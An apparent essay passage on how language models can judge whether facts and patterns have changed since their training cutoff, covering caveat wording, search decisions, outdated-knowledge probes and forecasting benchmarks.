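Models can use what they already know to reject some false claims without seeing any news. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 invented claims about eight events that the model said came after its cutoff. The model reported no reliable basis for judging more than half of the claims about the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, but only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum. The figure for the forum was lower because conspiracy theories about it, such as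 the one about implanted microchips, are older than the cutoff.

A rule such as "claims that resemble old hoaxes are false" is itself a learned regularity, and a similar rule may be part of why ChatGPT dismissed the capture of Maduro. Making a model more skeptical of every report would lead it to accept fewer false ones but reject more true ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to judge how likely each report would be to appear if nothing had changed.

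### What makes a report good evidence

The colleague's rejection would be weaker evidence of a change if the model found it in an online forum instead of hearing about it from the user, because people who have had a bad experience are more inclined to post. If rejected applicants are ten times as likely to post as accepted ones, about 53% of posts would describe a rejection under the old criteria and 91% under the new ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1.7, so the chance that the criteria have changed rises only from 26% to 38%.

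Repeated reports can also mislead. Five independent rejections would raise the chance of a change to 99.9%, but five websites that copied one post count as a single rejection, which would raise it to 64% at most. A model can check whether the reports share wording, a source or a date. Documents with independent sources, such as the bank's price list and a broker's recent cases, are much stronger evidence than many copies of one report.

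The model should be equally careful about dates. A page that gives the old lending limit is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because old pages usually stay online after a rule changes and the model would probably find that page either way. The model should also consider when the change took effect, as Qwen3-235B's estimate for February showed. The best single document comes from whoever controls the rule and gives the date from which the new version applies.

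A lack of evidence for a change is evidence against it when the change should have left a trace. If a bank would almost certainly announce new criteria on its website, and the current page still lists the old ones, a forum post claiming that the criteria have changed probably describes an unusual applicant. But a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a statistical relationship hasn't weakened, because nobody has to announce that kind of change.

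A report of change is also easier to believe if a reader can separately confirm that what sustained the regularity has changed, as it did for tailored job applications.

### Unfamiliar questions as a warning

Signs of change can also appear in the questions people ask, before anyone knows the answers. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied 802,863 markets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They trained sets of small decision trees, rather than language models, to predict from the text of a new market whether it would attract at least $1,000 in bets.

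The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen market that reached $1,000 above one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.940 on markets from the same period as its training data, but only 0.577 when it was trained on markets up to the end of 2025 and tested on later ones.

Meanwhile, many new kinds of bets had appeared on Polymarket, such as whether the price of a cryptocurrency would rise in the next 15 minutes. Mahrous and Di Pietro replaced the numbers and dates in each question with blanks and found that 77% of the later markets used a question form that was not in the training data. The model scored 0.575 on these and 0.778 on familiar forms.

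They then used recent data to retrain parts of a related model that predicted the amount of money bet. The old version explained 1% of the variation in betting across the later markets. Updating only how it represented the text raised this to 25%, and updating only the relationship between the text's features and the betting raised it to 77%. The old model still represented the questions fairly well, but the same features now went with different amounts of betting. Shifting all its predictions by a constant could not help, because it ranked the markets in the wrong order.

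Mahrous and Di Pietro propose tracking the share of unfamiliar question forms as an early warning. Anyone can count these forms on the day they appear, while the betting totals arrive later. Mahrous and Di Pietro haven't yet tried the method on a second upheaval, and the growth of these short bets may have been a one-off.

A language model could use a similar sign. If a user asks about a type of mortgage it has never seen, the market has probably changed since its cutoff, and the model should search for current approval rates even if the user didn't ask about them. Familiar wording is only limited evidence that nothing has changed. Even on question forms it had seen in training, the Polymarket model scored well below the 0.940 it had reached within a single period.

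## How should a model say that a pattern may have changed?

Once a model has estimated the chance that a pattern has changed, it has to decide whether and how to mention it. The model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor guide to when a warning is needed, because its confidence largely depends on how consistently its training text supports the answer. If every page from before the cutoff gives the same figure for a bank's lending limit, the model will be confident in that figure even if the bank has since changed it.

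### Confidence and change

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues tested this with single facts rather than patterns, such as who coaches a team or who owns a company. They asked six models with 2 to 9 billion weights about years after the models' training cutoffs. They counted a fact as changed if the correct answer in April 2026 differed from the correct answer at the model's cutoff.

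The researchers first tested eleven existing methods for detecting signs of doubt or error. They scored each by AUC, which here is the chance that a method gives a changed fact a higher warning score than an unchanged one. The averages ran from 0.49 to 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of these methods use the probabilities of the words in the answer. Another repeats the question and checks whether the answers agree, but a model that learned a former coach's name tends to give that name every time.

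A probe did much better. This is a simple formula that combines numbers from inside the model as it answers into a single value. Elbadry and colleagues fitted it on facts they had labeled as changed or unchanged, then tested it on other facts. It scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. When they fitted it on 17 kinds of fact and tested it on an eighteenth, it still averaged 0.82.

The model's weights can't contain news from after the cutoff, so the probe must pick up something that predicts change. Part of this is probably how often such facts change. The researchers also tried a formula that uses nothing from inside the model:

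chance of change = 1 − exp(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of past changes per year and t is the time since the cutoff, so this is the hazard-rate calculation from earlier. It scored 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so it used information beyond the rate. Some of that information might come from mentions in the training text of coming elections, expiring contracts or how long someone has held a post, though this is a guess.

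In a simulation, a system could check only 20% of its answers. The share of outdated facts it caught depended on how it chose what to check:

| Basis for choosing | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 24% |
| Probe fitted to predict whether the answer is correct | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first word or word piece of the answer | 45% |
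| Past rate of change and time since cutoff | 49% |
| Probe fitted to predict change | 63% |

Uncertainty about the first word caught more than twice as many as random checks, so confidence is of some use. Its AUC was probably near 0.5 partly because models are also unsure when they invent answers about things that haven't changed. The gains in overall accuracy were smaller. Accuracy was 76.5% with the change probe and 71.7% with random checks. Gains in practice might be smaller still, because every simulated check returned the correct answer.

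Elbadry and colleagues leave legislation and medical guidelines to later work, so it is an open question whether a probe could detect an outdated rule or relationship. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals. The formula based on past changes requires no such access, and a model can apply it in its written reasoning.

Training can also make a model's confidence more informative. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained models on news articles from 2010 to 2018. For one model, they put the publication year before each text. They then had it fill in blanks about later years, such as where the Space Needle will be in 2022, or where the NBA All-Star Game will take place.

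Uncertainty here means how widely the model spread its probability over fixed lists of cities and countries. It grew fastest for events that move often. For things that rarely or never move, it stayed roughly level until 2022 and then began to rise. A model trained on the same articles without the years showed the same ordering less clearly, and a model without the news training stayed equally confident about everything.

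The researchers wrote only 86 of these questions, and some have more plausible answers than others whatever the year. In a separate test, none of the models could predict the new answers when facts had changed after training. But Dhingra and colleagues show that a model can learn to be less confident about some facts than others as time passes, which it must do to give a useful warning.

### Five ways to answer one question

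Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2026. In December 2027, a user who earns 50,000 asks whether their bank is likely to lend them 215,000. According to the training text, the bank lends up to 4.5 times salary, or 225,000, and approves 90% of similar applicants. The earlier estimate gives a 26% chance that the bank has since changed its criteria.

The model could begin with a general disclaimer:

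> "My training data ends in June 2026, so some information may be out of date. You should have no trouble getting this loan."

This disclaimer doesn't specify which information may be out of date, and the second sentence is written as if the first weren't there. The model could attach the same disclaimer to an answer about the melting point of bismuth. A warning that appears whether or not a change is likely doesn't help the user judge whether a particular answer is out of date.

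A dated claim is more specific:

> "In mid-2026, your bank lent up to 4.5 times salary, which would be 225,000 for you."

A statement such as "in mid-2026, the lending limit was 4.5" stays true whatever the bank does later, and the user can see that it is a year and a half old. They still have to know whether a lending limit is likely to change in that time. The model should give the date of its evidence rather than its training cutoff. If most pages that mention the 4.5 limit were written in 2024, "in mid-2026" overstates what the model knows.

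The model could instead state the condition on which its answer depends:

> "If your bank still lends up to 4.5 times salary, 215,000 is within its limit."

Stating the condition lets the user check or dispute it, but doesn't indicate how likely it is to hold. The model must also have identified the right condition, and its explanation of what keeps the pattern in place may also be out of date.

A probability supplies the missing likelihood:

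> "Your chance of approval is probably about 80%. It was about 90% for people like you, but there's roughly a one in four chance that the bank has changed its criteria."

The probability in this answer helps a user who has to decide now. For example, someone who would pay for a property survey only if the chance were at least 75% can go ahead. The second sentence shows that the bank may have changed its criteria, which a range such as "70% to 85%" would hide. A user with time to call the bank can find out whether it has.

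Finally, the model can name a sign that would show that its answer no longer holds:

> "If the bank's website now gives a limit below 4.3 times salary, 215,000 is too much."

The user knows where to look and what the result would mean. The figure of 4.3 (215,000 divided by 50,000) is more useful than the old limit of 4.5, because a cut to 4.4 would make the condition "if your bank still lends up to 4.5 times salary" false without affecting this user. The weakness of this form is that some changes, such as income becoming a worse guide to default, leave no sign the user can check.

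A good answer to this user could combine several of these forms in a few lines:

> "Your bank would probably lend you 215,000. In mid-2026 it lent up to 4.5 times salary, which would cover that. Banks change these limits every few years, so it's worth checking its website before you pay for a survey. A limit below 4.3 times salary would rule this loan out."

For the share of borrowers who default, the best a model can do may be to give a dated figure and a wider range, such as "About 2% in 2025, but a recession could have doubled it." The model needs no caveat when it says that a longer loan costs more in total at the same interest rate.

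### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists outdated information as one source of uncertainty, alongside gaps in knowledge and unclear requests (OpenAI, 2025, version of October 27). As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It should say more about its uncertainty when it is less certain or when an error would do more harm. This favors adding a caveat for the mortgage applicant but not for someone merely curious about lending limits.

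OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "If my information is up to date", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. For uncertain quantities, it recommends round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges. That is a sensible default for casual questions, but a model following it wouldn't give the 80% figure to a mortgage applicant who has a decision to make and hasn't thought to ask for a number. OpenAI also suggests that instead of asking the user a trivial question, a model can state an assumption that the user can correct. That advice concerns what the user meant, but it applies equally well to assumptions about the world.

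The document's example of outdated knowledge is a question about the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and gives about 6.97 million as of January 2025. The rejected answer puts the population "currently" at 6.11 million, according to the 2022 census. The word "currently" is a mistake because the figure is dated. But a population can't plausibly grow by 14% in two or three years, so most of the gap must come from differences between the two sources. A model that treats every difference between its memory and a search result as a change over time will infer changes that never happened.

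OpenAI revises the Model Spec over time, so the current wording may differ. The company describes the document as partly a target, "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly".

Anthropic publishes the standing instructions that its models receive in its own apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model its June 2026 cutoff and the current date, and instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from that later date. This describes the task well, since such a person would expect some things to have changed and would have a fair idea which.

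The more specific instructions mostly concern news and single facts. For current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If it can't verify a claim about later events without searching, it should neither confirm nor deny it. This rule would have prevented the flat denials that Maduro had been captured, but it applies equally to a rumor and to detailed reports that a user has pasted in.

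Anthropic also writes, "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude says so". Taken literally, this would require a warning on almost every answer about lending, medicine or law. But in other lines, Anthropic asks for brief caveats and for a mention of the cutoff only when it is relevant. Under these instructions, the model has to judge which patterns are likely to have changed.

A developer can also tell a model directly about a particular change. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the instructions for Claude Opus 5 about export controls introduced after the model's cutoff. According to the passage, the model knows of these events only from the notice and should check for newer information when it can search. This gives the model the news and a reason to treat it as dated. But somebody has to write each notice, so the method suits a few prominent events better than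 thousands of lending rules.

### When to look it up

If the model can search, it may not need a caveat. A search takes time and computing power, so it is worthwhile when

p × C > s

where p is the chance that a change has made the answer wrong, C is the cost of that error and s is the cost of searching.

For the mortgage applicant, p is smaller than the 26% chance of new criteria, because some changes wouldn't affect a loan of 4.3 times salary. If half of the possible changes would affect it, p is 13%. Suppose a wrong answer would lead the user to spend 400 on a survey for a loan they can't get, and a search costs 0.20 in computing and waiting time. Then p × C is 52, far above 0.20, so the model should search. It should search even if p were one in a thousand, so the uncertainty about the hazard rate doesn't affect the decision here.

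If a novelist wants the same lending limit for a minor scene, the harm from an error, C, might be 1, so p × C is 0.13 and the search isn't worth it. A model doesn't need to search for the melting point of bismuth even when C is 10,000, because the chance that it has changed is practically zero.

The simple rule assumes that searching settles the matter. A search can also miss a real change or suggest one that didn't happen. If q is the chance that it reveals a real change, and r the chance that it misleads the model when nothing has changed, the rule becomes

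p × q × C − (1 − p) × r × C > s

This assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. Suppose a landlord asks how well income predicts whether tenants pay on time, there is a 30% chance that the relationship has shifted enough to matter, and the harm from an error is 20. The simple rule gives 6, which favors a search. But suppose a search has only a 5% chance of finding usable evidence of a shift if there was one, and a 2% chance of misleading the model if there wasn't. Then the expected benefit is 20 × (0.30 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.02, which is too small to justify the search. Searching for a change in whatever sustains the relationship may be more likely to succeed, as it was for freelance proposals.

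The model should base p on how often such patterns change and how old its evidence is. Existing systems often rely on confidence instead. In a separate comparison on four models, Elbadry and colleagues found that the best of nine such methods caught an average of 34% of outdated answers when it could look up 20% of the questions, compared with 66% for their probe. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfident models that fail to search when they need current information and underconfident ones that look up things they already know.

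When the model can't search, it can use the same comparison, now with the user's time, to decide whether to suggest that the user check. If five minutes on the bank's website are worth 3 to the mortgage applicant, a check that saves 52 on average is worth the time. The model should give the novelist the answer without suggesting a check.

### The case against caveats

Caveats can make readers trust a correct answer less. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a related finding. A developer who wants users to like its model therefore has a reason to make it sound confident.

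The persuasive advantage of a confident answer may not last. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies of human speakers in which confident people were persuasive at first but, when they turned out to be wrong, lost more credibility than people who had hedged. This matters for outdated patterns because a confident answer can be right for years and then become wrong for every user at once. But the evidence concerns trust in people, and a reader's trust is only a rough guide to whether they make better decisions. A reader who trusts an answer about a lending limit a little less, but checks the limit, has benefited from the caveat.

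A second objection is that a model's caveats may be uninformative. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence. Even if they matched perfectly, they wouldn't help much here, because internal confidence is a poor guide to whether a pattern has changed. A caveat such as "banks change these limits every few years" is easier to trust because it gives a reason the reader can assess.

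Frequent warnings also lose their effect. Suppose 5 of a model's 100 answers rest on an outdated pattern. If all 100 carry a warning, only one warning in 20 is justified, and many readers will stop checking. If the model warns only about the 20 answers with the highest estimated chance of change, and catches 49% of the outdated ones as the formula did in the simulation, about one warning in eight is justified. But about half of the outdated answers then carry no warning, and readers may assume that nothing has changed. The model can reduce this risk by dating claims wherever the date matters. A phrase like "in 2026, the limit was" is short and doesn't sound like an alarm.

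OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It gives no values, but any set of values in this order implies when to hedge. For example:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 10 |
| Hedged and right | 8 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −5 |
| Confident and wrong | −20 |

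Hedging lowers the score by 2 points when the answer is right and raises it by 15 when the answer is wrong, so it is better than answering confidently when the chance of being wrong is above 2/17, or about 12%. Above 62%, giving no answer is better than hedging. The mortgage answer has a 13% chance of being wrong, so it only just warrants a caveat on these values. If a confident error lost 100 points instead of 20, as it might for a drug dose, the threshold for hedging would fall to about 2%.

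Training often uses much cruder scores. Hu and colleagues point out that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, because a model that admits it doesn't know scores no better than one that guesses wrongly. They also warn that a model taught to say "I don't know" may withhold things it does know. Both problems apply to outdated patterns. A developer who rewards every mention of the cutoff will probably get a model that mentions it everywhere, including in answers about arithmetic. The developer has to reward caveats where a change is likely and penalize them elsewhere.

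## How can one test whether a model reasons well about change?

A developer who wants to reward caveats only where change is likely needs to measure how well a model judges change. The quickest way is to test the model on past changes. A tester could find a bank that tightened its lending criteria in 2024, tell the model that it is 2023, and ask how likely the criteria are to last another year. But if the model's training text runs to 2026, it may answer well by remembering the new criteria instead of judging how likely the old ones were to change.

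### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Some researchers have dealt with this by instructing models to use only knowledge from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether the instruction works. They took 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, and told nine models to use no knowledge from after January 1, 2023. The answers to 201 questions came out before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the other 276 after the latest.

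They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets. But they did better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference. When the models answered directly, the remaining gap averaged 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer questions were only slightly harder. The paper compares this gap of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but the 0.13 seems to be for models without the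 instruction.

Li, Wang and colleagues also looked at when the error rose for two of the models. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff four months later. On questions from the last three months of 2024, which only DeepSeek-V3.2 could have trained on, its error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions from after both cutoffs. Harder questions can't easily explain why the two models' errors jumped at different dates.

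Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the leak. Over 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later events. One exception came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and listed parliaments that had already ratified the membership. The models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations but had the largest gaps.

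The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, probably because a model trains on far more text about an election than about a company's quarterly figures. A test based on one bank's lending criteria might therefore leak very little, but one based on a famous broken pattern, such as the Phillips curve, would be almost useless.

### Changing only the date

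A tester can also check, without knowing the right answers, whether a model leaks knowledge it was told not to use. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave models the current US interest rate, growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told the models to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any time after it. They then repeated the request with the same figures but dated it February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times.

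One test covered 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each date. None of the three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed for interest rates, inflation or growth. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

In November 2008, for example, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. When given the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower numbers. When the date was changed to 2030, they emphasized inflation more. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible argument for expecting a recession without mentioning the real crisis. That argument looked suspicious only when compared with the model's response to the false date.

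A second version of the test allows the model to use all its information from before the forecast date. All three models failed this too, but leaked outcomes are not the only possible explanation. A model forecasting from May 2021 may legitimately use background information about the pandemic, and it has no such background for the same figures dated 2030. Even if no outcomes leak, tests on the past can overstate how well a model will forecast the future, because its training data cover 2021 in detail, while its only information about next year will be whatever someone gives it.

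A model that reasons well about change could fail the first version for a good reason. If its knowledge ends in 2005, it should rely more on the economic relationships it learned when the forecast date is 2008 than when it is 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev partly checked for this by setting the knowledge limit at August 2025 and moving the forecast date through the following ten years. The forecasts mostly changed little, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. So sensitivity to dates alone probably doesn't explain the large differences around 2008.

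### Material that the model cannot have seen

The cleanest remedy is to ask about events after the training cutoff, but this is slow. If each bank changes its criteria at a rate of 0.2 times a year, only about 10% of banks will have done so after six months, and 26% after a year and a half. Comparing several models also requires questions about events after the latest of their cutoffs, so each new model makes more of the old questions unusable.

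Training cutoffs are also easy to get wrong. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) treats Polymarket bets as new to the models if they were settled on or after June 30, 2025. But the paper's own table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, so about two fifths of the questions treated as new to that model fall within the period its training data covers.

Fresh opinion polls provide many new answers at once. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 questions that nine polling organizations asked in October and early November 2026, after all sixteen models in the study had been trained. The models predicted what share of people would choose each answer. The paper expresses each model's accuracy as the size of a random sample that would do equally well, so a model "worth" 20 respondents is about as accurate as a poll of 20 people.

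The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on older surveys and 7 to 49 on the new polls. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate, so the higher figures don't mean that the models predict recent opinion better. Among the older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on the six other survey programs. It had probably memorized some of the General Social Survey's published results.

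Fresh polls remove that problem, but a model can predict a new poll well because opinion hasn't moved. For 44 questions that one poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone predicted the new one as accurately as a sample of 286 respondents, while models without it matched samples of 18 to 86. When Claude Fable 5.2 received the earlier result, it adjusted it by less than one percentage point on average and matched a sample of 390. Such a small adjustment was sensible for polls typically 12 days apart, but it reveals little about how the model would handle a gap of 18 months. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the new poll with the last one before the training cutoff and look separately at the questions on which opinion moved.

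The study also suggests that being out of date wasn't the models' main difficulty. On four weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents without help, 31 after seeing that week's results from other polling organizations, and 54 after seeing answers to other questions from the same survey.

Researchers can also train a model only on old text, so that it has no later knowledge to ignore. Kocur (2026) did this in *Wieszcz-XIX*, using about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The largest resulting model was much worse at predicting words from after 1918 than words from the period, but modern Polish models were not. In principle, researchers could ask such a model which customs and prices of 1918 would last, and check its answers against the century that followed.

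In practice, these models are too weak for that. Kocur's largest has 349 million weights and can only continue a text. Kocur lists some bigger projects, including TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1913, and ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The amount of surviving text limits how large a historical model can usefully be, and training a leading commercial model for each year would be extremely expensive. A small model's results may also be a poor guide to how the model a developer wants to release would perform.

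It is hard to keep later text out of a collection of period documents. Kocur found 13 scans of modern editions that library catalogs had dated to the right period. Searching for later dates also caused false alarms. Scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a genuine document from 1908 mentioned a loan that ran until 1968. Later text from the literary source may still make up as much as 0.38% of the final collection, and nearly half of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct.

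### Why some models barely beat a base rate and others match professionals

Two recent forecasting results seem to contradict each other. Li, Li and Cong gave six models the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions and nothing else. They compared the models with a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, the overall share of questions that ended in "yes". On questions settled from June 30, 2025 onward:

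| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 0.183–0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 |
| Same probability for every question | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models beat the base rate, but not by much. A newer version or a more expensive model did no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the constant forecast uses the true share of "yes" answers, which nobody would have known in advance.

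In the summer of 2026, by contrast, a team of the ten best forecasting bots on Metaculus roughly tied with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

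Access to news is probably the largest reason for the difference. The Polymarket models had only their weights, while the Metaculus bots could research each question. According to Metaculus, the winner of the spring 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches and then combines multiple forecasts. But search doesn't explain the whole difference, since Metaculus also entered its own simple bots, most of which used a standard prompt and a news service, and only one finished in the top 20.

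The Metaculus team also included only the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274, they trailed the professionals by 12 points. The two studies used different questions, models and opponents too, and no experiment has varied these one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, also compares AI systems with people with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes its results from 2026. But according to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, so a system could have outscored most of them by copying the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when it shouldn't. Good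 Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a system that copies a price does rely on traders to notice a change.

Even real forecasting skill is different from noticing that a familiar pattern has broken. One Metaculus question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15, 2026. The possible change is stated in the question, so a bot can search for news about it. A mortgage applicant who asks about their chances doesn't mention that the bank may have new criteria, so the model has to consider that possibility without being prompted.

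Forecasting tournaments also reward models for expecting little change. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for questions that run for a few months, because most things don't change in that time. But a bot that followed it too closely would still do well on average while missing nearly every case where a pattern broke.

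### When scores don't fall after the cutoff

Li, Li and Cong also compared older questions with newer ones. The Claude models did no better on questions settled by the end of 2024, which their training text could have covered, than on later ones. They scored 0.196 to 0.220 on the older questions. This looks like evidence that they weren't relying on memory, although Li, Wang and colleagues found large leaks on Metaculus questions.

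The fame of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Polymarket has many bets that hardly anyone writes about. For all four Claude models, heavily traded questions were harder than lightly traded ones in the newer set but not in the older set, as one would expect if the models remembered only famous outcomes.

Similar scores on material from before and after a model's training cutoff don't rule out leaks into its training data. *Test of Time* used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored about two points higher, on average, on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. When models were instead asked to fill in words removed from the papers' abstracts, scores were mostly lower for papers from after the cutoff.

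They then reworded programming problems from LiveCodeBench without changing the solutions, and no longer saw the clear decline that earlier research had found. Rewording helped less with questions about news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's decline shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, while GPT-4 went from a small decline to a gain.

To find out why, the researchers took 40 papers known to be in OLMo2's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The new wording made the connection between the answers and the source papers much weaker, even though the model had trained on those papers.

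A tester who reworded questions about lending and found no decline in scores could draw the wrong conclusion, because the model might still know the outcomes. Steady scores on mathematics don't measure how a model handles change, since proved theorems stay true.

### A test built for patterns

A more direct test would follow a fixed set of patterns over time:

1. Soon after the model's cutoff, write down several hundred patterns and their current values. Include rules, base rates and relationships.
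2. Measure all of them again 18 months later. Decide in advance what counts as a change, such as a shift of more than five percentage points in an approval rate.
3. Match each changed pattern with unchanged ones from the same field, with a similar age and wording.
4. Give the model today's date and ask how likely each pattern is to still hold.
5. In a separate conversation, ask an ordinary question that relies on the pattern without mentioning it, and record whether the answer warns that the pattern may have changed.

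The list of regularities to test has to be drawn up before anyone checks which ones changed, as when measuring a hazard rate. Otherwise, famous changes will dominate the list. If every question in a test concerns something that changed, a model can also do well by always assuming a change.

If the test doesn't match patterns that changed with similar ones that didn't, a model could score well just by knowing that tax rules change more often than melting points. A good model should also have some idea which tax rules are at risk. But the matching can go too far. If two banks are identical in every respect the model could know about, and only one has changed its criteria, the model should give both the same probability of change. The matched patterns should therefore differ in what keeps them in place. For example, one rule might have an expiry date, or one measure might recently have become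 the basis for a bonus. The tester could also repeat the questions with a few documents from after the cutoff, to see how well the model uses evidence.

A wrong answer can also come from a false memory of the old pattern instead of poor judgment about change. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models about past events on Polymarket and then about open questions. Misremembering the outcomes of similar past events was linked to worse forecasts about three times as strongly as having no memory of them. They couldn't show that the false memories caused the bad forecasts, and they compared the forecasts with market prices because the outcomes weren't known yet. Still, a tester should first ask the model for the old value and separately analyze the patterns it never knew.

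### Scoring the answers

Suppose 26 of 100 patterns have changed after the 18 months. The outcome is 1 for a pattern that still holds and 0 for one that doesn't. A model that says "95% likely to still hold" every time has a Brier score of

0.74 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.26 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.237

If it says 74% every time, the score is

0.74 × (0.74 − 1)² + 0.26 × (0.74 − 0)² = 0.192

The second model is calibrated but doesn't distinguish the patterns that changed from those that still hold, which it must do to improve further. If it gives a probability of 90% to 60 of the patterns, of which 54 still hold, and 50% to the other 40, of which 20 still hold, its score falls to 0.154.

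Li, Li and Cong use a standard formula that separates these two abilities:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate the first two terms, one groups the patterns by the probability the model gave them. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of patterns in the group that held. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share, here 74%. Uncertainty depends only on the test and is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192 here.

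| Stated chance that the pattern still holds | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 0.044 | 0 | 0.237 |
| 74% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 90% for 60 patterns, 50% for 40 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.154 |
| 90% for 80 patterns, 10% for 20 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 99% for 60 patterns, 1% for 40 | 0.101 | 0.038 | 0.255 |

The last model sorts the patterns into the same two groups as the third, but its probabilities are so extreme that it scores worse than a model that can't tell the groups apart. A developer could fix this by training it to give less extreme ones, whereas a model that gives 74% every time needs better knowledge or reasoning. A tester should therefore report both terms along with the total. For comparison, Claude Opus had a discrimination of 0.034 and a miscalibration of 0.012 on the later Polymarket questions.

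The scores depend heavily on the share of patterns that changed. If fewer than about 16 of the 100 had changed, saying 95% every time would have scored better than saying 74%. If the tester used equal numbers of changed and unchanged patterns, a model with an accurate sense of how often things change would look overconfident. The matched set therefore works for measuring discrimination, but calibration has to be measured on the full list from the first step.

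A hundred patterns is also a small sample. The difference of 0.044 between the first two models has a standard error of about 0.018, even if the patterns change independently. If a single new regulation accounts for 20 of the 26 changes, the test contains only about seven separate events. Several hundred patterns from many fields would give a more reliable result.

### Counting needless caveats

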